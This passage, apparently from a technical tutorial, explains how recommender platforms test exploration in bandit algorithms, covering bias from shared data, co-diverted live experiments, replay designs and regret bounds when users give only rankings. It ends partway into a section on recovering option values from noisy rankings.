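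Nikolaou and Terzi compared their algorithm with five others on three test problems. It did better than three of them on every problem. A 2024 algorithm by Pasteris and colleagues had the lowest regret on all three, and a method from 2008 also beat theirs on two. The 2024 algorithm has a √T guarantee for a narrower class of values, which covers pages where each user takes their favourite option, as in the film example. A platform with that kind of page would probably do better with the 2024 algorithm for now.

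## A short-video platform's live tests of exploration

Exploration has an immediate downside for a platform, while most of the benefit comes later and goes to other users. To test whether it is worthwhile, a platform would normally run an A/B test, giving an exploring algorithm to some users at random and the old algorithm to a control group. But both algorithms usually learn from the same pool of data, so data from the exploring group also improves the control group's recommendations.

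Suppose a platform has an established video worth 0.50 per view and ten new ones, nine worth 0.40 and one worth 0.70. The control group uses the old algorithm, which does not show a video until there is data on it. The exploring group's algorithm shows each new video 100 times, and we assume this is enough to identify the good one. Each group has 10,000 views. Over the first 1,000, the exploring group averages 0.43 and the control group 0.50. After that, the shared data is enough to identify the best video, and both algorithms show it for the remaining 9,000 views.

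| | Exploring algorithm | Old algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with shared data | 0.673 | 0.680 | −0.007 |
| Test with separate data | 0.673 | 0.500 | +0.173 |
| Same algorithm for all 20,000 views | 0.687 | 0.500 | +0.187 |

In the ordinary test, exploration appears slightly harmful, although using it for everyone would raise the average by 0.187. With separate data, the test correctly shows a gain but slightly understates it, because the loss from exploring is spread over 10,000 views instead of 20,000.

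Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias. They found signs of it in a test on a large recommender, where some countries got an algorithm that favoured recently published content and control countries kept the old one. Engagement with recent content was higher in control countries whose viewing overlapped more with that of the countries with the new algorithm. Among the countries with the new algorithm, overlap made almost no difference. The overlap wasn't random, so this evidence is only suggestive.

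### When the test picks the wrong algorithm

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when shared data reverses the result of a test. In their model, two users arrive in each round, one for each algorithm, and both algorithms learn from both users. The greedy rule has linear regret when it runs alone. When it shares data with UCB1, its regret stays below a constant, while UCB1 still incurs regret from its own exploration. Over T rounds, the greedy rule therefore looks better in the test by order log T, although UCB1 is better by order T when each runs alone.

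The greedy rule does so well because UCB1 keeps its averages accurate. Suppose UCB1 has shown the best option at least 4 ln t/Δ² times by round t. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this option's average is too low by Δ/2 is then at most 1/t², and the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite. If a worse option's average is too high, the greedy rule shows that option and the average comes down.

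The test still identifies the better algorithm if the other one is worse because it explores too much. Its unnecessary exploration worsens its own users' recommendations just as much when the data are shared.

Li and colleagues suggest tracking overall performance while the platform gradually moves users to the apparent winner. If performance falls as that algorithm gets more traffic, the test probably picked the wrong one. In the example with ten new videos, raising the old algorithm's share of 20,000 views from 50% to 90% lowers the overall average from 0.677 to 0.597, because the platform takes longer to find the good video. On a real platform, a change in season or in the supply of videos could also cause this drop.

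### Splitting the videos as well as the users

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of tests by Google researchers on one of the largest short-video platforms, which had billions of users. The researchers wanted to know whether exploration increases the number of videos that gain an audience. An ordinary test can't measure this, because a video that becomes popular with the exploring group is also available to the control group.

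They therefore split the videos as well as the users, and called this a user-corpus co-diverted experiment. Each group of users could receive only the videos assigned to it, and all of a creator's videos went to the same group. The shares of users and videos had to match, such as 5% of each. If 5% of users had explored the whole catalogue, each video would have received only about a twentieth of the exploration it would get after a full launch.

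The control group had the normal system, which did not deliberately explore. For the other group, the platform reserved some slots for new videos and videos with few positive interactions. It chose candidates similar to what the user had watched, and the usual model ranked them.

Su and colleagues measured the result with the "discoverable corpus", the number of videos that pass a given number of positive interactions within a given period. Once a video had received enough positive interactions, it became ineligible for the reserved slots, and only later interactions counted towards the measure. This prevented videos from counting just because the platform was promoting them.

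| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gain stayed at around 50% even at the thresholds for the most popular videos, so exploration did not mostly help mediocre ones. The gap in the seven-day measures also widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that found an audience.

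### Did a larger pool make users more satisfied?

A second experiment tested whether users benefit from having more videos to discover. For four weeks, two groups, each with 5% of traffic, used the normal system, but one group had a random share of the catalogue hidden. The hidden videos varied by user but stayed the same for each user throughout, so no video disappeared from the platform. The system fetched extra candidates to make up for the hidden ones. To hide 20%, for instance, it would fetch 125 candidates instead of 100, leaving about 100 for the ranking model.

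The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model trained on satisfaction surveys, fell significantly, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in the discoverable corpus. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by enlarging this corpus.

This conclusion combines two experiments, neither of which measured the whole effect. The second experiment shrank the catalogue, and adding videos may help less than removing them hurts. It also hid already popular videos along with obscure ones. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may be proportional only within a certain range and that the benefit could level off.

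Exploration can also improve the ranking model by giving it more varied data. A three-month test with 5% of traffic measured this effect by training one model on data collected with exploration and another on data collected without it. Both models then served users without any exploration. The model trained on exploratory data led to higher satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over the three months. The test doesn't show whether this gain outweighs any loss of satisfaction during exploration, because the users being compared weren't shown exploratory recommendations.

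Finally, Su and colleagues tested a more selective method, the Neural Linear Bandit. It applies Thompson sampling to the last layer of the ranking model, so the platform explores more when the model's prediction for a particular user and video is uncertain. In an ordinary six-week test with 0.3% of traffic in each group, the number of satisfied daily users rose and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The positive result is encouraging because the groups shared data, which probably hid some of the benefit.

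In a test that split both users and videos, this method increased the number of videos with more than 100 later interactions by 5.33% and the number with more than 1,000 by 5.66%. Reserved slots produced much larger gains of 119.4% and 58.5%. A platform that wants to help many new videos may therefore need to reserve slots for them.

### A test in two stages

Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, tested exploration on Meta's short videos without splitting the catalogue. They sorted videos into a few hundred topics and added a UCB bonus to the ranking score, which was larger for topics that a user had rarely seen. The test had two stages:

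1. For three weeks, the exploring group and the control group used a ranking model trained on everyone's data.
2. For the next two weeks, each group had its own model, trained only on its own data.

The number of videos played rose in the exploring group at first, but the group's lead over the control group then shrank. The lead grew again in the second stage, and the overall gain was around 0.5%. We would expect this pattern if the control group had been benefiting from shared data.

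Training separate models keeps each group's data out of the other's model, but each group has to be large enough to train a good model, which was feasible on a platform with over a billion users. The two stages also took place at different times, so novelty or a change in the available videos could explain part of the pattern. Because both groups shared the same catalogue, the test couldn't measure whether exploration helped more videos reach an audience.

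### Reusing one algorithm's evaluations for the other

Even with separate data, comparing two bandit algorithms takes a lot of traffic. Each algorithm's choices depend on its earlier results, so a run with 10,000 users gives one observation of its total reward, not 10,000 independent ones. Meng and colleagues propose a design called Artificial Replay to reduce the number of users needed:

1. The first algorithm runs on real users, and the platform records every evaluation.
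2. The second algorithm starts with no data. When it chooses an option, it receives the first algorithm's earliest unused evaluation of that option.
3. If there are none left, the platform shows the option to a real user.

This differs from the replay of Yahoo's logs, which skipped a visit if the choices didn't match. In Slivkins's terms, both algorithms read the same tape of evaluations for each option, each at its own pace. The number of real showings is therefore the sum, over all options, of the larger of the two algorithms' show counts.

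Suppose restaurants A and B have means of 0.6 and 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds, the first algorithm shows A 920 times and B 80 times, and the second shows A 970 times and B 30 times. The design needs only the larger count for each restaurant, so it takes 970 + 80 = 1,050 real showings instead of 2,000.

It also removes most of the luck from the comparison. With these show counts, the second algorithm is better by 5 on average. If we treat the counts as fixed and the ratings as yes/no, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 22. With shared evaluations, the standard deviation is about 5, because the two totals differ by only 50 evaluations of each restaurant.

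Meng and colleagues prove that the estimated difference is unbiased. If both algorithms have sublinear regret, the expected number of users needed is T plus a term that grows more slowly than T. But the proof assumes that each option's evaluations always follow the same distribution. If a video goes out of fashion between the two runs, the second algorithm receives outdated evaluations.

### What each design leaves out

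| Design | What it prevents | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | One algorithm learning from the other's users | Enough data in each group |
| Users and videos split | The same, and videos gaining popularity across groups | Enough videos in each group |
| Whole countries or other clusters | Most sharing between similar users | Little overlap between clusters |
| Artificial Replay | One algorithm influencing the other's choices, and much of the random variation | Option values that don't change |

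Brennan and colleagues compared the first three designs in simulations with 100 users and 1,000 videos or other items. All three reduced the bias. In the main comparison, splitting both users and items worked best. Clustering worked least well, but it didn't introduce the error that comes from giving an algorithm less data or a smaller catalogue.

*The Price of Isolation* (2026) measured that error on a real platform by running the same algorithm in every group and giving some groups fewer new posts. In those groups, brief views of new posts fell by 1.2%, views of at least three seconds by 12.6%, and completed views by 19.0%. Completed views of established posts rose by 0.5%, so users partly switched to those. A test with a small share of the catalogue may therefore underestimate how well an algorithm that relies on new posts would do after a full launch.

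This was one reason Pinterest didn't split its catalogue. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds that splitting it would be too expensive across search and several kinds of recommendations, and that user results from a small part of the catalogue don't reflect the full service. Each such test also makes the service worse for the users in it, which limits how many tests the company can run at once.

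### How recommendations can narrow over time

A system trained on its own recommendations can gradually narrow what it shows. If the model underestimates new posts, the platform shows fewer of them, so the next model has even less data on them. Pinterest's engineers describe this problem and say that giving more weight to the existing data on new posts isn't enough. Overestimates don't last as long, because the platform shows the overrated posts and learns that users don't like them.

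Guo and colleagues found signs of such a loop in their control group. They estimated how likely each of 30 broad topics was to be a user's favourite and compared these estimates with what the platform recommended. The mismatch was larger for more active users. The platform had better evidence about which topics might suit these users, but it didn't seem to be trying those topics.

Recommendations may also change what users like. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) model a user whose interest in an option rises slightly after each click and falls slightly after each showing without a click. If the interest level is μ, the chance of a click is

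$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}.$$

When μ is above 0, a click is more likely than not, so each showing raises the interest on average and makes the next click more likely. The paper defines a feedback loop as a change in interests that grows without limit. It credits Jiang and colleagues with showing in 2019 that, under mild assumptions, such a loop occurs unless the number of available options grows at least in proportion to time.

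Khritankov and Pilkevich then add two kinds of randomness. Random variation around the user's interest, with an average of zero, doesn't stop the loop. But the loop stays limited if users sometimes lose interest. Suppose this happens with probability q in each round, and the user keeps a share s of the current interest and otherwise starts afresh. For an option that the platform keeps showing, and in which the user starts with some interest, expected interest stays below

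$$\bar\delta\left(\frac{1}{(1-s)q}-1\right),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average size of one change. With the paper's value of 0.005 and a complete loss of interest (s = 0) once in 100 rounds on average, the limit is about 0.5, which corresponds to a click probability of 62%. If it happens once in 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 5 and the click probability is over 99%.

In simulations with at most ten options, the loop appeared even when the platform chose at random, although interests grew more slowly. So in this model, exploration alone doesn't prevent the loop. We don't know how well the model describes real users, because its parameters weren't estimated from behaviour.

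### Live results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have mostly tried to make exploration more selective. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter on a large short-video service at Google, in an experiment that split both users and videos. The filter withholds a new video from a user if the user's predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's estimated satisfaction rate.

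Suppose the model predicts a 25% chance that a video will satisfy a user, and the video has satisfied 4 of its first 10 viewers. If all satisfaction rates were equally likely beforehand, the cutoff is about 14%, so the user can still see the video. Once the video has satisfied 40 of 100 viewers, the cutoff rises to about 31%, and the platform saves it for people more likely to enjoy it. The filter reduced exploratory showings by 20%, while the number of videos the system could recommend grew by 10%.

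A platform can also explore less by keeping what it has already learned. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested this for options added while Thompson sampling was already running. The existing system started learning from scratch each time an option was added. Two versions that kept the earlier results reduced the share of showings that went to losing options from 64.1% to 52.1% and 50.6%. The main engagement measure rose by only about 0.2% in both cases, though the gain was statistically significant.

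Pinterest measures the long-term value of new posts by showing some users only posts created before the test began. The comparison group also gets new posts but loses an equal number of posts at random, so both groups have catalogues of the same size. In 2025, new posts increased shopping sessions by 18.5%. From 2024 to 2025, the gain in successful sessions of all kinds grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. For example, if new posts had added 2% to sessions in 2024, a 24% increase in that gain would bring it to about 2.5%.

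The holdout measures the value of new posts, and exploration accounts for only part of this. Separate tests, which split only the users, give some idea of how much. In the section that recommends related posts, one of Pinterest's exploration bonuses has the form

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta n}},$$

where n is the number of times a post has appeared, and α and β set the size of the bonus and how quickly it shrinks. Unlike UCB1's bonus, it doesn't grow while a post goes unshown. It increased engagement with little-known posts by 3.1%, and a more complex version based on the ranking model added another 5.3%. Better features for the ranking model increased it by 18.5%, and a separate pool of promising new posts by 16.9%. The platform therefore gained more from judging new posts better and making them available than from the bonus itself.

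Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, report a test on the video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. They tried to introduce users to new categories by adding random videos to the candidates from categories each user hadn't seen in the past 15 days. The number of newly discovered categories changed by +0.12% and total views by −0.17%, and neither change was statistically significant.

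The platform had more success with videos that its ranking model had scored highly in the past 30 days but that hadn't appeared on the page. Adding these increased newly discovered categories by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%, with no significant change in total views. The benefit went mainly to the most active users, because the platform had few such videos stored for people who rarely visited.

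Fan and colleagues conclude that exploration fails when a platform promotes videos whose performance its model can't predict well. But their tests split only the users into groups, so the tests couldn't show whether random exploration would help later users or improve the model. Reusing high-scoring videos also can't correct the model's underestimates, because a video that the model wrongly scores low never enters the pool of reused videos.

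## A restaurant platform that receives only rankings: why learning can fail

The platforms discussed so far received numbers, such as ratings, clicks or completed views. A platform may instead receive only a ranking. For example, a customer tries three restaurants and ranks them from best to worst, without saying how much better one was than another. People often find this easier than giving scores that mean the same thing every time. In other cases the numbers exist but are private. An advertising platform can count the clicks that a campaign brings, but its clients may not want to reveal their revenue.

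In the model of Liu and colleagues, the user tries the K restaurants on the page and ranks them. The platform never observes the restaurants' values, but its regret still depends on those values.

The model has two kinds of user:

- A one-time visitor ranks the restaurants by what they are worth today, and then leaves for good.
- A long-lived user remembers earlier visits and ranks the restaurants by their own average experience of each. This is the empirical mean, so it covers only the visits that the platform sent them on.

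The platform knows how often it has sent a long-lived user to each restaurant, but not what the averages are.

### How noisy a ranking is

Users don't always put the better option first. Liu and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, in which the noise depends on a temperature τ. If A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the user puts A first with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_A/\tau}}{e^{r_A/\tau}+e^{r_B/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)/\tau}}.$$

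The score is today's value for a one-time visitor and the empirical mean for a long-lived user. The table shows how often A comes first against two rivals when A's score is 0.6.

| Temperature | Against 0.5 | Against 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | practically 100% |

For longer rankings, the model picks the first-place option with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, then fills each later place the same way from the remaining options. If A, B and C have scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and the temperature is 0.1, A comes first 71% of the time, and B then beats C 88% of the time, so the user gives the correct order in about 62% of rankings.

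Noise makes a single ranking less reliable, but it also helps the platform learn how much better one option is than another. At a temperature of 0.1, a platform that sees A beat B 73% of the time can work out that the gap is 0.1. At 0.01, A beats either rival nearly every time, so the platform learns which option is better but not by how much, and this is the main obstacle to learning.

### Fixed values

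If values are fixed and each ranking comes from a new visitor, finding the right order is fairly easy. By Hoeffding's inequality, 44 rankings of A and B at a temperature of 0.1 are enough for the better one to come first in most of them with 99% probability. At a temperature of 1, about 3,700 are enough.

Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, study this problem for a broad class of noise that includes the Plackett–Luce model. Their algorithm requires only an upper bound V on the noise variance. When the noise is large compared with ε, it needs on the order of V/ε² rankings, up to logarithmic factors, to correctly order every pair of restaurants whose values differ by at least ε. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Learning is harder if each visitor names only a favourite, because a restaurant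 that is rarely anyone's favourite then yields little data. These results concern the accuracy of the final order, not the regret incurred while learning.

A long-lived user is harder to learn from. In *Bandits with Ranking Feedback*, Maran, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) study a platform that shows one option per round, then sees a noiseless ranking of all the options by their average results so far, including those it didn't show. Suppose the first option gives 1, the second gives 5, and the first then gives 5. The averages are 3 and 5, so the second option stays ahead even though each option's latest result was 5.

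UCB1 doesn't work here because it adds a bonus to each option's average, and the platform has no averages. Explore-then-commit does work, since it depends only on which option is ahead at the end of the test. If the test shows each option about $T^{2/3}$ times, the regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}$.

### Why logarithmic regret is impossible

With numerical evaluations, UCB1 achieves regret of order log T on every problem with fixed means. Maran and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this with rankings alone. Their proof compares three worlds, shown here with a narrow gap of 0.01.

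| World | Mean of A | Mean of B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | 1 | 0 | A |
| Narrow lead | 0.50 | 0.49 | A |
| Narrow deficit | 0.50 | 0.51 | B |

In the first world, every ranking puts A first. Each time the platform shows B, it adds 1 to its regret. If its regret is at most ln T, it can therefore show B at most ln T times on average, or about 14 times in a million rounds.

In the second world, A may also come first in every ranking. This happens if A's average stays above 0.495 forever and B's stays below it, which has a positive probability for the same reason that a bad restaurant on the review site could keep its lead. The platform then receives the same rankings as in the first world, so it shows B just as rarely.

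The third world differs from the second only in B's mean. Any particular set of outcomes from h evaluations of B is at least $(0.49/0.51)^h$ times as likely in the third world as in the second. With h = 2 ln T, this factor is about $T^{-0.08}$, which is still about a third after a million rounds. So the platform has a substantial chance of continuing to show A and losing 0.01 per round. Expected regret in the third world is therefore at least of order $T^{0.92}$.

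If the platform had received numbers, it would have noticed that A's average was near 0.5 instead of 1, and that B was close behind and needed more testing. With only rankings, it can tell that the two options are close only when they swap places, which may never happen.

### Two algorithms for fixed values

The first algorithm by Maran and colleagues, DREE, explores slightly more than logarithmically. In round t, it shows any option that has been shown fewer than f(t) times, and if there is none, it shows the leader. The function f has to grow faster than ln t, for example like $(\ln t)^{1+\delta}$ with δ > 0. On any fixed problem, regret eventually grows no faster than f(T).

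It can take an extremely long time to reach that point. The bound also contains a term proportional to ln T, with a factor that grows like

$$e^{(2/\Delta^2)^{1/\delta}},$$

where Δ is the gap. For a gap of 0.1 and δ = 1, this is $e^{200}$. A comparison with the Lai–Robbins bound shows why. For restaurants with means of 0.6 and 0.5, a good rule with numerical feedback has to show the worse one about 49 ln T times in the long run. $(\ln T)^2$ exceeds this only when ln T is above 49, or after about $10^{21}$ rounds. With δ = 2, it happens after about 1,100 rounds, but the platform then has to show every option at least 2,600 times in a million rounds.

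Maran and colleagues prove that this kind of weakness is unavoidable. Suppose an algorithm's regret grows at most like $T^\alpha$ on each fixed problem, with a factor that depends on the gaps, and at most like $T^\beta$ whatever the gaps are. Then

$$2\alpha+\beta \ge 1.$$

If an algorithm's regret on each fixed problem grows more slowly than every power of T, its worst-case regret over all gaps must be nearly linear in T. If its worst-case regret is of order √T, its regret on some fixed problems must grow at least about as fast as $T^{1/4}$. UCB1 avoids this trade-off with numerical feedback, where it has both logarithmic regret on each problem and worst-case regret near √T.

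The second algorithm, R-LPE, aims for the best worst-case performance and needs to know T in advance. It shows all remaining options equally often and uses the whole history of rankings, not just the latest one. About ln T times, it compares every pair of options. If each has been shown m times, an option stays only if it ranked above each rival in at least m²/T of the m rankings taken when they had all been shown equally often.

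In a million rounds, an option with 10,000 showings must therefore have led each rival at least 1% of the time, and one with 100,000 showings at least 10% of the time. The requirement starts low because even a better option can trail for a long time after a bad start. As showings increase, trailing nearly all the time becomes stronger evidence that an option is worse.

For normally distributed evaluations, R-LPE's regret is at most

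$$62\,N^4(\ln T)^2\sqrt{T}.$$

The regret bound grows almost as slowly as it does with numerical feedback, but it includes huge factors. With two options and a million rounds, it is about 190 million. Simulations better show how the algorithms behave in practice. Over 200,000 rounds with four options whose means were close together, DREE's regret appeared linear and R-LPE did better. When the gaps between means were at least 0.25, DREE did better with δ set to 1 or 1.5. A platform would therefore need some idea of the gaps to choose between the two algorithms.

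### When values change

Liu and colleagues allow values to change in any way between −1 and 1. They prove three lower bounds on regret:

| User | What the user ranks | Temperature | Regret is at least of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time visitors | All options or only those shown | 0.1 or less | T |
| Long-lived | All options | At most of order 1/(T log T) | T/log T |
| Long-lived | Only the options shown | At most of order 1/log T | T |

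The reasons are different in each case, and so is what it would take to avoid the problem.

### The same rankings in two different worlds

For one-time visitors, rankings show how often one option beats another but not by how much, which regret depends on. Suppose there is no noise and option a beats option b on 60% of days. If it wins by 0.1 and loses by 0.5, its average advantage is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.14. If it both wins and loses by 0.1, its average advantage is +0.02. In both cases, the platform sees option a in first place 60% of the time.

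A user with a higher temperature reveals more about the size of a difference, but Liu and colleagues show that this still isn't enough at a temperature of 0.1. In both of their worlds, b is always worth 0. The value of a is drawn independently in each round:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Lower value of a | −0.5, with probability 4/13 | −0.02, with probability 0.58 |
| Higher value of a | 0.15, with probability 9/13 | 0.10, with probability 0.42 |
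| Average advantage of a over b | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| How often a comes first | 56.8% | 56.8% |

In the first world, *a* comes first 0.7% of the time on bad days and 81.8% on good days, which averages to 56.8%. In the second world, the figures are 45.0% and 73.1%, with the same average. On bad days in the first world, *a* is a very bad option, but a visitor can only rank it last, and would nearly always do so even if it were somewhat less bad.

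Since the rankings follow the same probabilities in both worlds, any algorithm will on average show option a equally often in both. If it gives option a a share x of its slots, it loses 0.05x per round in the first world and about 0.03(1 − x) in the second. The larger of these two losses is smallest when x is about 38%, and the platform then loses about 0.019 per round in either world, or 19,000 after a million rounds. Showing both options every time doesn't help, because more rankings only give a better estimate of the 56.8%, which is the same in both worlds.

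This argument depends on the sign of the average advantage. The calculation gives +0.03 for the second world, but Liu and colleagues print −0.03 in their conference slides, which would make b the right choice in both worlds.

The result also depends on the platform's goal. In research on "dueling bandits", where the platform compares options directly, the goal is often to find the option that wins the most comparisons. Option a does so in both worlds, and rankings are enough to find it, but they aren't enough to find the option with the higher total value.

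### A long-lived user who ranks everything

A long-lived user's ranking depends on averages, so it reflects how good or bad each experience was. If the user also learns the value of every option in each round and ranks them all, the platform always knows which option has the highest total so far. But a ranking without noise doesn't show whether the leader is ahead by 0.5 or by 1,000, so the platform can't tell how soon the lead might change.

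Each simple way of responding to the ranking can go wrong:

- If the platform always shows the leader, the other option may be worth 1 in every round and take the lead immediately. The platform earns nothing, while each option earns about half the possible total.
- If the platform splits its showings equally for m rounds before moving to the leader, the leader may be worth 1 during those m rounds and the other option during the next m. The platform then earns m/2, while either option alone would have earned m.
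- If the platform never moves to the leader, it loses half the possible total when the leader stays good.

Liu and colleagues prove that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order T/log T. The average loss per round still goes to zero, but too slowly to help much, since 1/log T only halves between a million and a trillion rounds.

This result applies only to users with almost perfect precision. After T rounds, a lead of 0.5 in the totals is a difference of 0.5/T in the averages, or 0.0000005 after a million rounds. A user with ordinary noise would rank each of the two options above the other about equally often, so the platform could tell that the two were close.

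### A long-lived user who knows only what they tried

The third result concerns a user whose averages cover only the restaurants the platform sent them to. This user's ranking can be badly out of date, like the average for restaurant C in the first example. Liu and colleagues use two worlds that have the same two options and are identical for the first 2T rounds. The table gives the values of a and b in that order.

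| Phase | Rounds | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |
| 2 | T | 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 2T | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Total | 4T | 0.1T and 2.2T | 0.9T and 0.6T |

The best fixed option is b in the first world and a in the second. Suppose there is no noise, and the platform shows one option per round and then learns which option has the higher empirical mean. Also suppose its regret is at most 0.01T after phase 1, after phase 2 and at the end of the first world. Its regret has to be low at the earlier points too, because both options might be worth nothing afterwards, and the platform could then never make up the loss.

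1. **Phase 1.** Each showing of b costs 0.1, so the platform can show b at most 0.1T times. It shows a at least 0.9T times.
2. **Phase 2.** By the end of this phase, b alone would have earned 0.2T. The platform earned at most 0.1T in phase 1, so it needs at least another 0.09T. Each showing of b earns 0.2, so it must show b at least 0.45T times.
3. **The averages after phase 2.** The average for b is at least 0.2 × 0.45T/(0.1T + 0.45T), or about 0.164. The average for a is at most 0.1. So b is ahead by at least 7/110, or about 0.064.
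4. **Phase 3 in the first world.** Showing b all the time would have earned 2.2T in total. The platform has earned at most 0.3T so far, so it needs at least 1.89T more. It must therefore show b at least 1.89T times, which leaves at most 0.11T showings for a.
5. **Phase 3 in the second world.** As long as b stays ahead, the platform sees the same rankings as in the first world and makes the same choices. Even if a gets all 0.11T showings at its new value of 0.4, its average is at most (0.9T × 0.1 + 0.11T × 0.4)/(0.9T + 0.11T), or about 0.133. This is still at least 0.03 below b's average, so the ranking never changes.

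In the second world, the platform therefore earns at most 0.1T in phase 1, 0.2T in phase 2, and 0.11T × 0.4 + 1.89T × 0.2 = 0.422T in phase 3. The total is at most 0.722T, while a alone would have earned 0.9T. If T is 1,000, the platform loses at least 178 over 4,000 rounds.

A single numerical evaluation of b in phase 3 would have prevented this, because it would have been 1 in the first world and 0.2 in the second. With rankings, the platform sees b ahead of a before and after the change in both worlds, so it doesn't notice the change. To bring a's average above b's in the second world, the platform would have to show a at least 0.24T times in phase 3. But showing a that many times in the first world would result in a regret of at least 0.14T.

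### Randomising doesn't solve the problem

Regret can be negative when values change, so a platform might try to offset losses in some runs with gains in others. Suppose it makes the best possible choice throughout the first two phases, so the averages are 0.1 for a and 0.2 for b. The table shows its final regret for three ways of handling phase 3.

| Choice in phase 3 | Regret in the first world | Regret in the second world |
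|---|---|---|
| Always show b | −0.1T | 0.2T |
| Test a until it takes the lead, for up to 0.5T rounds | 0.4T | −0.2T |
| Test a with probability 1/3, otherwise show b | 0.07T | 0.07T |

The last row is the best balance between the first two, and the expected regret is still linear. In their own proof, Liu and colleagues allow for randomness by requiring each main step to hold with probability of only one half. The two worlds then produce the same rankings with probability at least 1/8.

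### What the platform gets to see in the proof

The printed proof of this result, Theorem 5.4, gives the lead after phase 2 as 7/1000 instead of 7/110. The error is harmless because the later steps don't use the figure.

More importantly, the proof sets K = 1. In the model, the user ranks only the restaurants on the page, and a ranking of one restaurant contains no information. Yet the proof treats the platform as if it learned the order of both averages after every round. Maran and colleagues study this kind of feedback, which gives the platform more information than the model does.

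The extra information makes the result stronger, because a platform that fails even when it always knows which average is higher also fails when it knows less. The argument also extends to pages with K slots per round. Every count in the five steps is multiplied by K, and the averages stay the same. A page that shows both a and b reveals their order, which the platform already knows in the proof.

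Maran and colleagues had proved that sublinear regret is impossible with changing values and noiseless rankings. Their proof also uses three-phase examples, but it guarantees a loss of only about 0.0006 per round, with values between 0 and 10. In the example above, the loss is about 0.04 per round, with values between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues also extend the result to users who make occasional mistakes.

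### How much noise the result allows

Noise in the first two phases doesn't matter, because the two worlds are identical until then. In phase 3, the user must put b first practically every time. With a lead of 0.03, the chance of a wrong order is at most $e^{-0.03/\tau}$, and this is no more than 1/T² if

$$\tau \le \frac{3}{200\ln T}.$$

The chance of even one wrong order in the 2T rounds of phase 3 is then at most 2/T. The paper prints the temperature limit upside down, as 200/(3 log T). When T is one million, the correct limit is about 0.001, but the printed formula gives 4.8. At that temperature, a user would put b first only slightly more than half the time, and the argument would fail.

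A user with a temperature of 0.001 can tell apart two restaurants whose averages differ by 0.005 more than 99% of the time. Few people are that consistent, so the theorem probably doesn't describe most real users. But it does show that more precise rankings won't necessarily make learning easier for a platform.

Slower change wouldn't help with such a user either. In the example where one-time visitors caused linear regret, values jumped up and down throughout, so the utility variation grew in proportion to T. Here the values change only twice, and the utility variation is about 1 in the first world and 0.6 in the second, however large T is. The algorithms that succeed with changing values therefore need some noise in the user's rankings. For a long-lived user who ranks only the options they tried, the algorithms also need values that change slowly.

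## Recovering option values from rankings of past averages

Noisy rankings show how far apart two options are as well as which is better. Liu and colleagues use this information to build algorithms with sublinear regret at a temperature that stays constant however long the platform runs.

Their algorithm for a long-lived user, who ranks restaurants by the average of past visits, has three steps:

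1. Estimate each option's empirical mean from recent rankings.
2. Compare successive means to find what the option was worth in each stretch of time.
3. Give these values to a standard learning algorithm, which chooses the next page.

One-time visitors rank by today's values, so for them the platform can skip the second step.

### From rankings to numbers

The platform picks one option as a reference and measures every other option by its advantage over that one. This is enough for choosing pages, because regret depends only on differences between the options' values. If every option were worth 0.1 more in some round, the platform and the best fixed option would both gain 0.1.

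Under the Plackett–Luce model, the chance w that an option beats the reference depends only on its advantage and the temperature τ. Solving the model's formula for the advantage gives

$$\text{advantage} = \tau \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

If an option beats the reference in 70% of rankings and the temperature is 0.5, its advantage is about 0.42. At the same temperature, an option that wins 50% of rankings has no advantage, and one that wins 30% has an advantage of about −0.42.

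Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of one option ranking ahead of another does not depend on what else is on the page. The algorithm can therefore compare two restaurants from a ranking of five just as it can from a ranking of two. If an option fills two slots and the reference comes between them, the algorithm counts half a win. It averages these results over a window of recent rounds in which both options appeared, and limits the estimate to between −1 and 1. If the two never appeared together, it sets the estimate to 0.

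A longer window gives a more precise win share, but it also includes older rankings. If a restaurant's value rises steadily by 0.001 per round, it has risen by about 0.1 since the oldest ranking in a window of 100 rounds.

The platform also has to know the temperature. If it assumes 1 when the true temperature is 0.5, it doubles every estimated advantage. The options stay in the same order, except that the cutoff at 1 gives all options with large advantages the same estimate.

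### When the temperature is too low or too high

Suppose an option's true advantage is 0.4 and the platform has 1,000 comparisons with the reference.

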